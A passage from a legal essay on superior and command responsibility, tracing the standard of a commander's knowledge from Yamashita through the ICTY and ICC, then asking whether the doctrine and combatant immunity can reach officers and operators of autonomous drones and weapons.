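The lawyers were probably right that the commission convicted Yamashita without finding that he knew of the crimes, though he may have known. The Supreme Court majority stated in a footnote that the commission could properly find him guilty "upon the facts found", which did not include knowledge. His conviction was still not based on strict liability, because the commission required both widespread crimes and the lack of any effective attempt to discover and stop them. It also considered his military difficulties, though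 it evidently gave them little weight.

National laws of the period differed in how they treated a superior's knowledge of the crimes. France punished superiors who had "organised or tolerated" crimes, and the Netherlands punished those who had deliberately permitted them. Both wordings imply knowledge. A Chinese law of 1946 punished superiors who had not fulfilled their duty to prevent crimes, but did not mention knowledge.

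### The Nuremberg judges on what a general must know

American tribunals at Nuremberg considered the question more carefully, using evidence that included files from the generals' own headquarters. In the Hostage case, decided in February 1948, the chief defendant was Field Marshal Wilhelm List, who had commanded the German forces in the Balkans while they shot civilians by the hundred in reprisal for partisan attacks. List said he had been away from his headquarters when many of the reports of the killings arrived. The judges replied that a commander cannot ordinarily deny knowledge of reports that his staff received for his benefit. If the reports were incomplete, he had a duty to demand better ones, and he could not use his failure to do so as a defence. They sentenced him to life imprisonment.

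In the High Command case, decided that October, the prosecutor Telford Taylor argued that commanders should be strictly liable for their troops' crimes, but he lost, as Parks notes. The judges reasoned that a general in a modern war must delegate and may assume that responsible subordinates will carry out the details lawfully. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission (1949), they held that "there must be a personal dereliction". If the commander had not ordered the crimes, his neglect had to be a "wanton, immoral disregard" of his subordinates' actions that amounted to acquiescence.

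The two judgments conflict less than they seem to. List's staff had the reports, so the judges in his case had to decide whether not having read them was a defence. The High Command judges rejected the idea that rank alone makes a general guilty, but they too convicted generals whose headquarters had received regular reports of executions. Still, the High Command judges would have been much more lenient than the Yamashita commission towards a general whom no report had reached.

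### Captain Medina and actual knowledge

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. In a television interview in January 1971, Taylor said that if a court applied the Yamashita standard to President Johnson, his advisers and General Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, there was a "strong possibility" that they would come to the same end as Yamashita.

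That summer the US Army tried Captain Ernest Medina, whose company had done most of the killing. The charges included involuntary manslaughter, on the theory that he had learned of the massacre while it was happening and had not stopped it. Medina said he had found out too late. The military judge, Colonel Kenneth Howard, instructed the jury that a commander is guilty only if he has *actual knowledge* that his troops are committing or about to commit a crime and wrongfully fails to act, and that presence at the scene was not enough. The jury acquitted Medina after about an hour.

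This instruction was narrower than the army's 1956 field manual, which also covered a commander who *should* have known, through reports or by other means. It was also narrower than the standard the Nuremberg judges had applied to List. A trial judge's instruction does not bind other courts, and Howard was applying American military law rather than international law. But it is hard to defend the contrast with Manila, where Yamashita was sentenced to death on findings that would have required a jury under Howard's instruction to acquit him.

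In 1977, states agreed on a treaty rule in Article 86 of Additional Protocol I. It covers superiors who knew of a subordinate's breach or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that one was happening or about to happen. The rule can therefore apply to a commander who did not know of the breach, but only if some information had already reached him.

### Effective control over subordinates

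The ICTY turned these precedents into a test with three elements: a relationship between superior and subordinate, the superior's knowledge or reason to know, and his failure to take necessary and reasonable measures.

The leading case on the first element concerned a prison camp at Čelebići in central Bosnia, where Bosnian Muslim and Croat guards killed, tortured and raped Serb detainees in 1992. Zdravko Mucić denied that he had been the camp's commander with authority over the guards. The judges convicted him in 1998 because he had in fact run the camp and could have stopped the abuse. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had coordinated work for the Bosnian forces in the area and was influential but had no power over the guards. The Appeals Chamber confirmed in 2001 that the prosecution must prove effective control over subordinates, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish their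 crimes. Formal rank is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish that control.

Under this test for command responsibility, a superior need not have directed the operation in which the crime took place, as long as he had the power to stop or punish the people who committed it. In claims against states, by contrast, the International Court of Justice requires effective control over the operation.

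The ICC has adopted the same definition. Spadaro reproduces a list of indicators that the court's judges drew up from earlier cases, including the power to issue orders and have them obeyed, to discipline or remove soldiers, to send units into battle and withdraw them, and to control weapons and money. She finds that most of them apply only to human beings, and so disagrees with Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), who think a machine can be a subordinate (*Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*).

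### What "had reason to know" means

The ICTY's statute covers a superior who "knew or had reason to know" of his subordinates' crimes. In *Čelebići*, the judges held that a superior has reason to know only if information available to him put him on notice that he should investigate. They rejected the prosecution's argument that the standard also covered a commander who lacked such information because he had not properly supervised his troops.

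The threshold for that information is low. It need not describe a particular crime, and the superior need not have read it. The Appeals Chamber gave the example of a commander who has heard that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or were drinking before he sent them on a mission. If they then commit a crime of the sort he had been warned about, he had reason to know. A commander who heard nothing because he never asked may have neglected his duty, but that does not make him guilty of the crimes.

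Another trial chamber soon adopted a lower standard. Tihomir Blaškić commanded Bosnian Croat forces in central Bosnia, where troops murdered more than a hundred Muslims in the village of Ahmići in April 1993. In 2000 the judges sentenced him to 45 years and held that a commander's ignorance is no defence if it results from negligence in his duties. In July 2004 the Appeals Chamber rejected that reading, reaffirmed *Čelebići* and warned that references to negligence in this context were likely to cause confusion. It also reduced his sentence to nine years, mainly because new evidence suggested that he lacked effective control over the military police who attacked Ahmići.

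A good argument for the *Čelebići* rule is that a commander convicted under it bears the stigma of his subordinates' murders or rapes, and mere carelessness doesn't seem to deserve that. The rule's weakness is that it gives commanders a reason not to set up channels through which warnings could reach them. The army can discipline a commander for that, but he can't be punished for it under international criminal law as the ICTY read it.

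### How far the duty extends

A superior has to take only the measures within his power. Enver Hadžihasanović commanded a corps of the Bosnian army in an area where foreign Islamist volunteers were also fighting. In October 1993 the volunteers abducted civilians and killed one of them. The trial judges convicted Hadžihasanović, partly because he could have used force to free the captives. The Appeals Chamber reversed that finding in 2008. It reasoned that if he had to attack the volunteers to make them obey, he did not have effective control over them.

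In July 2003 the Appeals Chamber had already decided in the same case, by three votes to two, that a commander is not criminally liable for crimes his subordinates committed before he took command. An officer who takes over a unit the day after a massacre, learns who did it and leaves them unpunished is therefore not guilty as their superior. Several judges have since criticised this result, which is difficult to justify because the new commander is often the only person able to punish the killers.

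Naser Orić commanded the Bosnian Muslim forces in Srebrenica, where guards beat Serb detainees and killed some of them in 1992 and 1993. A trial chamber sentenced him to two years in prison for failing to prevent these crimes. The Appeals Chamber acquitted him in July 2008. The trial judges had identified only one culpable subordinate, the commander of the military police, and had not established that he was criminally responsible or that Orić knew or had reason to know of his crime. A commander can be convicted of failing to prevent or punish a crime only if the prosecutor proves that a subordinate committed one. The prosecutor need not name every perpetrator or convict him first.

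### Article 28 of the Rome Statute

At the ICC, a military commander can be guilty under Article 28 of the Rome Statute if he knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" that his forces were committing or about to commit crimes. For other superiors, such as ministers, the prosecutor must prove that they knew or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes. The drafters were stricter with military commanders because armies give them far more power over their subordinates than civilian officials usually have.

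ICC judges first interpreted "should have known" in 2009, when they confirmed the charges against the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba. They held that the phrase requires commanders to actively find out what their troops are doing, whether or not any information is available, and that a negligent failure to do so meets the standard. The ICTY had rejected this reading in *Blaškić*.

The table applies each standard to a commander whose troops murdered civilians and who could have stopped them. In one version, reports of earlier murders reached his headquarters but he did not read them. In the other, no reports arrived because he had never asked for any.

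| Standard | What the prosecution must prove about knowledge | Unread reports | No reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamashita commission, 1945 | No effective attempt to discover widespread crimes | Guilty | Guilty |
| Hostage case, 1948 | That reports reached his headquarters, or that he failed to demand them | Guilty | Usually guilty |
| High Command case, 1948 | Neglect so extreme that it amounts to acquiescence | Probably guilty | Seldom guilty |
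| Medina instruction, 1971 | Actual knowledge | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| ICTY, *Čelebići* and *Blaškić* | Available information that put him on notice | Guilty | Not guilty |
| ICC, military commanders | That he should have known in the circumstances | Guilty | Guilty if he was negligent not to ask |
| ICC, other superiors | Knowledge, or conscious disregard of clear information | Not guilty, unless he ignored them on purpose | Not guilty |

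The differences are smaller in practice because judges can infer actual knowledge from the circumstances. Judges may not believe a commander who claims that he never looked at a month of reports.

Article 28 also requires that the crimes happened "as a result of" the superior's failure to exercise proper control. Buchan and Tsagourias describe this causation requirement as introduced by the statute. The ICTY had refused to require causation in *Blaškić*. A commander cannot cause a crime by failing to punish it afterwards, so ICC judges decided in 2009 that causation matters only for failing to *prevent* crimes, and that it is enough if the failure increased the risk of them.

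### The conviction and acquittal of Bemba

In October 2002 Bemba, who led a rebel movement in northern Congo, sent about 1,500 of his fighters into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president put down a coup. The fighters murdered, raped and looted until they withdrew in March 2003. Bemba stayed mostly in Congo. In March 2016 the trial judges unanimously convicted him in the ICC's first conviction under Article 28, and they later sentenced him to 18 years.

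The judges found that he actually knew of the crimes, from his commanders' reports, intelligence and foreign radio broadcasts, so they did not have to apply the "should have known" standard. He had set up inquiries, warned his troops in a speech and had a few soldiers tried for minor looting. The judges thought these measures half-hearted and aimed mainly at protecting his movement's reputation. They also listed other measures he could have taken, such as withdrawing the troops.

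In June 2018 the Appeals Chamber acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. The majority held that many of the individual crimes in the conviction lay outside the charges, and that the trial judges had misjudged his response to the rest. The trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of investigating crimes in a foreign country from a distance, failed to deal properly with evidence that he had written to the Central African authorities about an inquiry, and given too much weight to his motives. The majority said that a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure, and that judges must not assess his choices with hindsight. It left causation undecided, and the judges disagreed about it in separate opinions.

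The majority was right that a court should identify what a commander could realistically have done. But the two dissenting judges had a strong case on the facts, since Bemba was in touch with his officers and could have recalled his fighters, as he eventually did. Distance from the troops is now a serious defence at the ICC, even for a leader with working communications, though it had counted for almost nothing at Yamashita's trial in Manila.

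### Article 28 in recent warrants

Since 2024 the ICC has used Article 28 mainly as an additional ground. According to the International Criminal Court (2024), the June 2024 warrants for Sergei Shoigu, Russia's former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of its general staff, list three possible grounds of guilt for the strikes on Ukraine's power grid: committing the crimes jointly or through others, ordering them, and failing to exercise proper control over the forces that carried them out. The March 2024 warrants for Kobylash and Sokolov list the same grounds. If prosecutors cannot prove who ordered a strike, they can still argue that these men had a duty to stop a campaign that went on for months. The announcement cites Article 28 as a whole, so it does not settle whether the court would treat Shoigu, a minister who also held a general's rank, as a military commander or as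 a civilian superior, who is liable only if he knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

In November 2024 the court relied more heavily on Article 28 when it issued warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. It treated both men as joint perpetrators of the alleged starvation of civilians in Gaza. On the charge of intentionally attacking civilians, it treated them only as civilian superiors who failed to prevent or punish the attacks. The judges found enough material to support that charge for only two incidents.

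A warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that a person committed a crime. The court has kept these warrants secret, so outsiders cannot see what evidence of knowledge the judges had. Bemba's is still the only conviction under Article 28, and the trial judges found that he actually knew about the crimes, so no ICC defendant has been convicted merely because he should have known. A Ukrainian court may be the next to consider the question. Ukraine added command responsibility to its Criminal Code in October 2024, shortly before it joined the ICC, and its courts can try Russian commanders in their absence.

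## Whether command responsibility covers a commander who relies on a machine

In all the command responsibility trials from Manila to The Hague, the commander's subordinates were people. An officer who relies on autonomous drones may command only a few people, and perhaps none of them intended a killing by the drones. To convict him as a superior, a prosecutor has to show that a subordinate committed a crime, whether that subordinate was the drone or someone who launched or programmed it. Scholars have argued mostly about the drone, although a case based on a person's crime is more promising.

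### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias wrote about autonomous cyber weapons, programs that find and attack targets inside computer networks, but their reasoning would apply equally to drones. A soldier makes many decisions himself, within limits set by superiors who supervise him and correct his mistakes. In their view, an autonomous weapon operates within the same system, except that the commander controls it by technical means. He can instruct it, confine it to an area, monitor it, replace it or withdraw it. These powers match several of the ICC's indicators of effective control.

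Spadaro replies that commanders make the same decisions about every weapon. An artillery officer moves, restricts and withdraws his guns, but they are not his subordinates. She argues that control over a tool differs in kind from control over people, who alone have legal duties. Armies teach soldiers general rules, rely on their common sense to apply the rules in new situations, and threaten to punish those who break them, but none of these methods works on a drone. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I also supports her, since it refers to members of the armed forces and "other persons" under a commander's control.

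The argument for treating weapons as subordinates has a further difficulty, because a more independent weapon is more like a soldier but leaves its commander with less control. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that control becomes doubtful when a weapon decides too fast for anyone to follow, or works where nobody can communicate with it. Their example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's nuclear site at Natanz. The site's network had no connection to the internet, so the worm's operators could not communicate with it once it was inside. Nor can operators communicate with a drone that has no radio link. Buchan and Tsagourias also accept that a commander is not responsible as a superior for a "rogue" weapon that pursues a goal outside his orders. Their theory therefore works best for closely supervised weapons, whose supervisors may well be directly liable anyway.

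### Whether anyone has committed a crime

A commander is guilty only if his subordinates committed crimes or were about to. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a machine might have the mental element of a crime, because it can register a target and predict that an attack will destroy it. But they prefer to rely on the physical act, arguing that a weapon that directly attacks civilians has done what the law forbids, and that this is enough to make the commander responsible for not preventing it.

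They give several reasons. A commander can be guilty without knowing who the perpetrators are, and he must intervene before a crime is complete. He is also guilty if he lets a mentally ill soldier kill civilians, even though the soldier has an excuse. Above all, they think command responsibility should punish the commander for neglecting his own duty, so the subordinate's guilt matters less. They concede that the wording of Article 28 of the Rome Statute instead makes commanders responsible for the crimes themselves.

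Spadaro answers that mental illness excuses a particular person in exceptional circumstances, whereas a machine can never form an intention. She sees no convincing reason to drop the requirement of a complete crime. The argument about unknown perpetrators is also weaker than it seems. If investigators find prisoners shot with their hands tied, they can infer that whoever shot them meant to do it, but after an autonomous attack there may be nobody whose intention a court could infer.

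Without the mental element, it is also hard to tell a crime from a lawful attack. An army may destroy an ammunition depot knowing that a few civilians nearby will probably die, as long as the expected harm is not excessive, and the physical result can be the same as that of a crime. Orić's acquittal also supports requiring the mental element, since the trial judges had not established that his one identified subordinate was criminally responsible.

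Her reading does leave one troubling case. Suppose a colonel receives a report that his drones mistake buses for armoured vehicles, and forgets to pass it on. A crew launches a drone in good faith and it destroys a bus full of civilians. The crew committed no crime, so the colonel has no subordinate's crime to answer for. The Rome Statute allows a prosecutor to charge someone with committing a crime through another person, even an innocent one, but the colonel would need to have intended the crime. He escapes liability because he left his crew uninformed. On the view of Buchan and Tsagourias, he could be guilty. The case is probably the best argument for changing the law, but it is not a good reason to think the law already makes him liable.

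### Punishment and reprogramming

A commander who learns of a crime must punish the culprit or refer the case to the authorities, but he cannot do either with a drone. Spadaro infers that the commander never had effective control over the drone, because effective control means being able to carry out these duties.

That inference is questionable because the test requires the ability to prevent *or* punish crimes, and a commander can often prevent a drone from attacking. Buchan and Tsagourias also point out that Article 28 requires commanders to "repress" crimes, which the trial judges in *Bemba* explained with verbs such as "subdue" and "restrain". They conclude that a commander can repress a weapon's crimes by sending it back for reprogramming or withdrawing it until engineers have fixed the fault. If the weapon is out of reach inside an enemy network, the commander may even have to warn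 the enemy.

Spadaro argues that reprogramming a drone serves none of the purposes of punishment, which are retribution, deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation. She contrasts it with fining a company or revoking its licence, which hurts the managers and owners, whereas reprogramming a drone hurts nobody. She overstates the point slightly, since switching a drone off does stop it from killing again. But reprogramming can substitute only for prevention. If it discharged the duty to punish, a commander whose operator had deliberately sent a drone into a crowd could comply by updating the drone's software and leaving the operator unpunished.

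Reprogramming a drone after an unlawful attack matters more to a commander's liability for later attacks than for that one. Under the ICTY's case law, an officer who takes over a unit is not liable for crimes committed before he arrived. But if he knows that the unit's drones have attacked civilians and does nothing about the fault, he may be responsible for crimes that follow under his command.

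### Superiors of operators and programmers

None of these obstacles arises when a person uses an autonomous weapon to commit a crime. If a lieutenant sends drones to a market to kill the people there, and his captain hears of the plan and does nothing, the captain is guilty, just as he would be if the lieutenant had used mortars.

The same rule covers the superiors of programmers, but the prosecutor must first prove a programmer's guilt, and questions of timing and knowledge make that difficult. Buchan and Tsagourias also treat some programmers as commanders of the weapon, in the exceptional case where a programmer outside the army fixes how the weapon will behave and an officer decides when to use it, trusting the programming without question. Their argument requires the weapon to be a subordinate, so it fails if Spadaro is right. A company manager could still be the superior of his engineers.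 In January 2000 the UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted Alfred Musema, the director of a tea factory, partly as the superior of employees who had joined in massacres, because he had the power to dismiss them.

Spadaro thinks the doctrine is most useful as a guide to what superiors must do beforehand. Operators need training in how the weapon works, how it can malfunction and how to switch it off. Their commander must understand it well enough to judge whether they can use it lawfully in the current conditions. He can order them to use it only in certain places, at certain times or with less automation, and should obtain reports on its attacks. Buchan and Tsagourias add that he should make sure engineers have tested the weapon and protected it against tampering, though he cannot be expected to check every line of code.

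### When earlier errors give notice

A commander rarely learns in advance that a weapon will attack the wrong people, but he may know that it has made mistakes before. According to Buchan and Tsagourias, he should have known of the danger if the weapon misidentified a civilian target in an exercise, if a technical report described a defect, or if the press or a security company reported erratic behaviour. He cannot plead that he did not understand the technology, and he must not simply trust the weapon's own data. Failing to install an available update that would have made the weapon more accurate could also count against him.

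They also recognise that nobody can infer knowledge from reports that are unintelligible or that arrive a fraction of a second before the attack. In their view, a commander who investigates a warning and reasonably but wrongly concludes that the weapon is safe is not guilty. That seems right, and unlike the ordinary rules on intent, it gives commanders a reason to investigate.

Spadaro argues that after a first malfunction the operator has probably committed no war crime, because he did not expect it, and so his superior is not liable either. But both now know of the danger. If the operator keeps using the faulty weapon and commits a crime with it, the superior is responsible for not having stopped him. To avoid liability, the superior may have to withdraw the whole system from use until engineers have repaired it.

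The weak point in this sequence is the operator's state of mind. At the ICC, one earlier mistake may be enough to put a commander on notice, but it is far too little to give his operator the virtual certainty that intent requires. If the operator launches another drone and it kills civilians, he has probably committed no crime under the Rome Statute, so there is no crime for which the commander can be held responsible. In a court that follows *Galić*, recklessness could be enough to make the operator guilty, and his commander could then be guilty too. Lowering the standard for superiors therefore achieves little unless the standard for operators is also low.

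### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A series of errors during the invasion of Iraq shows how quickly commanders can receive notice of a weapon's faults. The American Patriot air defence system uses software to classify the objects on its radar, and its crew can let it fire by itself. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The software had mistaken the plane for a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide. The British inquiry partly blamed overly broad classification criteria and thought the plane's identification equipment had probably failed.

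The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot took the radar for an enemy's and destroyed it. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy Hornet near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). The screens showed an incoming ballistic missile, probably a false track, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as they were ready, though nobody had ordered it to shoot.

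By then the officers in charge of the Patriots had plenty of information. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the incidents, wrote that operational tests before the war had shown weaknesses in the automated system. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later noted that the coalition had flown some 41,000 sorties while the Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi missiles. With more than 4,500 friendly flights for each missile, even a low rate of false alarms seriously endangered allied pilots.

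No prosecutor treated the shootdowns as war crimes. The crews believed they were under attack, and the rules on targeting protect civilians, not allied aircrew whom their own side hits by mistake. If the third aircraft had been an airliner, the officers would have found it hard to defend leaving the software in automatic mode ten days after the first deaths, because they had notice that it could misclassify aircraft. They would still probably not have been guilty as superiors at the ICC, because a crew that feared a missile would not have been virtually certain of hitting an airliner and so would have committed no crime.

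### Proposals to extend the doctrine

Some scholars would change the law to hold such officers responsible. Peter Margulies's *Making Autonomous Weapons Accountable* (2017) proposes that commanders owe a duty of "dynamic diligence". They would have to keep assessing what the weapon had learned, make sure people could intervene, and limit its operating time, range and expected civilian harm. A commander who neglected these duties could be responsible for the weapon's unlawful attacks. Neha Jain's *Autonomous Weapons Systems: New Frameworks for Individual Responsibility* (2016) also considers adapting superior responsibility, and explores recklessness and negligence as standards for people who cannot foresee exactly what a weapon will do.

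Spadaro doubts that such changes are necessary or useful. She fears they would always make whoever was nominally in control liable for negligence, contrary to the principle that nobody should be punished without fault. Convicting a commander of his troops' murders when he merely failed to prevent them is already controversial, and she thinks the changes would make this worse.

Her objection is strong against a rule that simply counts the weapon as a subordinate, but weaker against Margulies, because his commander would have broken a specific duty. The label of the conviction would still be a problem, since failing to review a weapon's logs is a much smaller wrong than attacking civilians. Germany's Code of Crimes against International Law suggests a way round this. It makes a commander's failure to supervise his subordinates a separate offence, punishable by up to five years in prison if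 the failure was intentional and three if it was negligent. That offence still depends on a subordinate's crime, but a legislature could create a similar one for officers who field an autonomous weapon without the required tests or limits and thereby cause civilian deaths.

Such an offence is more likely to be created in national law, because an amendment to Article 28 would take effect only after seven-eighths of the ICC's member states had ratified it. According to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, in April 2026 the GGE chair proposed a duty to operate autonomous weapons under "a responsible chain of command and control". That duty would at least make it easier to say which officer had neglected which responsibility.

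### Discipline without a war crime

Militaries already hold officers to account for things that are not war crimes. James Kraska (2021), of the US Naval War College, prefers the term "command accountability", which covers administrative and disciplinary measures as well as criminal responsibility. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, gives an example from US Navy Regulations. A captain who is asleep when her crew's negligence causes a collision with another ship loses her command, because she was responsible for building a crew that could act properly without her.

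Commander Bryce Benson, for example, was in his cabin when his destroyer, the *Fitzgerald*, hit a container ship off Japan in June 2017 and seven sailors drowned. The Navy removed him from command within weeks. It also charged him with negligent homicide, but dropped that charge and later all the others, and finally issued him a letter of censure. Removal from command requires no proof of intent and no crime by a subordinate, so it could easily apply to an officer whose drones had killed civilians. But it gives the victims' families very little, and the army that chose the weapon decides whether to do it. Filler himself warns that senior leaders may claim they didn't know and leave the blame with people lower down.

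The military offence of dereliction of duty falls between removal and a war crimes trial in severity. Under Article 92 of the American Uniform Code of Military Justice, a prosecutor must prove that the accused had a duty, that he knew or reasonably should have known of it, and that he neglected it. The maximum for negligence is three months in prison, or 18 months if someone died or suffered grievous injury. An officer whose orders required him to read a drone's test results, and who launched it without doing so, could be guilty even if nobody had committed a war crime. Punishment can be very light. In April 2002 Major Harry Schmidt, an American pilot, killed four Canadian soldiers when he bombed their exercise near Kandahar. The Air Force first charged him with manslaughter, but then found him guilty of dereliction in a disciplinary hearing, reprimanded him and fined him about $5,700.

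In the United States, such duties can come from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that people who authorise or operate autonomous weapons do so with appropriate care. It also requires realistic testing and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. A dereliction charge could rest on these rules if they gave a particular officer a clear task, but general phrases such as "appropriate care" hardly do that.

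The approval process has been difficult to observe from outside. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed senior review. By 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), officials said reviews had begun but would not say which weapons were involved. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review for urgent military need.

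The current version of the directive dates from January 2023 and may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and to review it every year. That deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to be public. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks to American and allied forces if the revision shortened testing or restricted human judgement (Gallego 2026). Shorter testing would also affect accountability, because a commander cannot be blamed for ignoring warnings that testing did not produce.

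### The commanders behind the Zaporizhzhia drone

Treating the drone of 6 July as a subordinate would add nothing to a case against its commander. If the petrol station was civilian and the planner knew it, a human had already committed a crime by sending the drone there. If the station was a military objective, the drone did not carry out the physical act of attacking civilians, because it was flying at a lawful target when it hit a wall. No one could redirect the drone after launch because it had no antennas.

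Command responsibility is much more useful against the superiors of whoever chose the station. Prosecutors would have to prove that someone under the commander's control had knowingly attacked a civilian object, though they would not have to name the planner. They would then have to prove the commander's own knowledge.

The circumstances suggest that officers above the launch crew had some knowledge. By Ukraine's account, the tests had been going on since May, and armies usually run tests to learn from them. According to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that Russian troops had also used AI-driven V2U drones against petrol stations in Kharkiv that May. The V2U is a different model, possibly flown by a different unit, so the attacks do not prove a common order. If prosecutors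 found such an order, they could directly charge the officer who gave it. Otherwise, they could argue that repeated attacks on petrol stations put every commander in the chain of command on notice.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when a drone flies without a link to its operator, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike. That is only partly true of this drone. Its operators received no signal from it, but Ukrainian investigators recovered its images and code, and Ukraine's emergency service reported the casualties the same day. A Russian commander could have learned from the news where the drone had come down. His duty to investigate would have begun then, if not earlier, and there is no public sign that anyone investigated.

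If the station supplied Ukrainian forces, the outcome would depend on the court. At the ICC, the launch crew would probably have lacked the required certainty that civilians would die, so neither the crew nor its commander would be convicted. Ukrainian law accepts indirect intent, so a Ukrainian court could convict a crew that knew its drones kept falling on housing, and then consider whether the commander also knew.

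The programmers' superiors may be harder to identify. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) traces the Molniya to civilian engineers and volunteer groups working at "garage" level, whose designs the state adopted after they proved effective in battle. If the people who trained the software were still volunteers, perhaps no officer had the power to discipline them. If they worked for a company, its director could be their superior, but the ICC would judge the director under its more lenient knowledge test for civilians.

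## Combatant immunity and mistaken killings

A prosecutor who cannot prove a war crime might try an ordinary charge instead. Killing people with a flying bomb is murder or manslaughter under the criminal law of almost any country, and war does not suspend that law. Yet if a soldier launched his drone lawfully and the enemy captured him, the enemy's courts could not try him for either offence. Combatant immunity protects lawful combatants from prosecution for acts of war that comply with IHL. (Combat immunity, a mainly British rule against negligence claims, is a different thing.)

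### Where the immunity comes from

No treaty explicitly grants combatant immunity. Under the Lieber Code, which the Union army adopted in 1863 during the American Civil War, a soldier's killings and other warlike acts were not individual crimes. Article 43 of Additional Protocol I gives members of a state's armed forces "the right to participate directly in hostilities", and lawyers reason that another state cannot punish them for using a right that international law gives them. The Third Geneva Convention of 1949, on prisoners of war, rests on the same idea. Article 87 forbids a captor to impose penalties on prisoners that its own soldiers would not face for the same acts, and Article 118 requires it to send prisoners home after active hostilities end.

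The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Possible claims of immunity* sets out when a member of an armed group has combatant immunity. The conflict must be between states, and the group must belong to one of them, answer to that state through its commanders, and have a disciplinary system that enforces IHL. The fighter must carry his arms openly, and the act in question must have complied with IHL. Combatant immunity does not exist in a war between a government and rebels, so a rebel who kills a soldier can be tried for murder even if he complied with IHL.

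Combatant immunity never covers war crimes. Under Article 44 of the protocol, a soldier who commits one remains a combatant and is normally a prisoner of war if captured. His captors may still try him for the crime.

Combatant immunity belongs to people. A drone cannot stand trial, so it needs no such protection, and calling it a combatant would not affect whether its crew have immunity. The Dutch prosecutors stress that some members of a group may have immunity when others do not, so a court has to consider the operator who launched the drone separately from the commander who ordered the launch.

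### A mistaken killing, step by step

Suppose a soldier lawfully launches an autonomous drone at a column of enemy army trucks, but an unforeseeable fault makes the drone attack a family in a car. The enemy later captures the soldier.

On its face, the captor's law of murder covers what he did, because he meant to kill people and many legal systems treat killing the wrong person as murder. A war crimes charge fails because he neither intended the family's deaths nor knew of a risk to them beyond the ordinary risks of war. He qualifies for combatant immunity because he belongs to a state's armed forces, the war is between states, and the launch complied with IHL. The captor therefore cannot convict him of murder or manslaughter either, and can hold him only as a prisoner of war.

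The result is less certain if the soldier was careless. The Dutch prosecutors first say that the immunity does not cover war crimes, and then that it requires the soldier to have complied with IHL. These limits differ, because a soldier can breach the duty to take precautions without committing a war crime.

| | If only a war crime removes immunity | If any relevant breach of IHL removes it |
|---|---|---|
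| Deliberate misuse | Not immune | Not immune |
| Reckless use | Not immune where recklessness is enough for a war crime | Not immune |
| Careless use | Immune | Not immune |
| Unforeseeable error | Immune | Immune |

Under the stricter version, an enemy court could convict a careless operator of manslaughter for a kind of killing that the ICC leaves unpunished. This version also fits the origin of the immunity better, because the right to fight never included a right to break the rules on fighting. The District Court of The Hague stated the stricter version in its Flight 17 judgment but did not have to apply it.

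However, it could expose captured soldiers to trial before enemy judges over any questionable decision about precautions. It also makes the dispute about honest mistakes more important. If a reasonable mistake about a target breaches the rule of distinction, as the purely objective reading implies, a soldier who did everything the law required of him could lose his immunity and face a murder charge. That is a good reason to prefer Pacholska's reading of the rule, under which he has not breached it.

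### Whether the immunity widens the gap

The argument that it does starts from a bargain in which each state gives up the use of its ordinary criminal law against enemy soldiers, who in return must obey IHL or face trial for war crimes. This works tolerably well for a soldier with a rifle, who can usually see whom he is shooting. Autonomous weapons may kill more civilians without anyone having the mental element of a war crime, which weakens the threat of trial but leaves the immunity as wide as before. The immunity also shuts out the state with the strongest motive to prosecute, which often has the wreckage and the witnesses as well.

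The opposing argument is that the immunity reflects a choice to permit lawful war. Without it, the soldier whose drone killed the family could be tried for murder, but so could a soldier whose drone hit the army trucks, because killing soldiers is also murder under the law of the dead soldiers' country. A court would be punishing both men for fighting, regardless of the fault in the drone. Soldiers who expect a long sentence whatever they do also have less reason to surrender or to spare civilians. The immunity exists to prevent trials like the one in March 2025, when a Russian military court convicted 23 Ukrainians, most of them members of the Azov unit, on charges that included terrorism, largely for having belonged to the unit.

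The second argument is stronger for unforeseeable errors, because nobody in the example did anything that deserves punishment and abolishing the immunity would only give prosecutors someone to charge. The first argument has more force for careless killings, since a manslaughter charge would address exactly what the operator did wrong. But a state can allow such charges without giving up combatant immunity, by holding that the immunity protects only soldiers who complied with IHL.

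### The murder convictions over Flight 17

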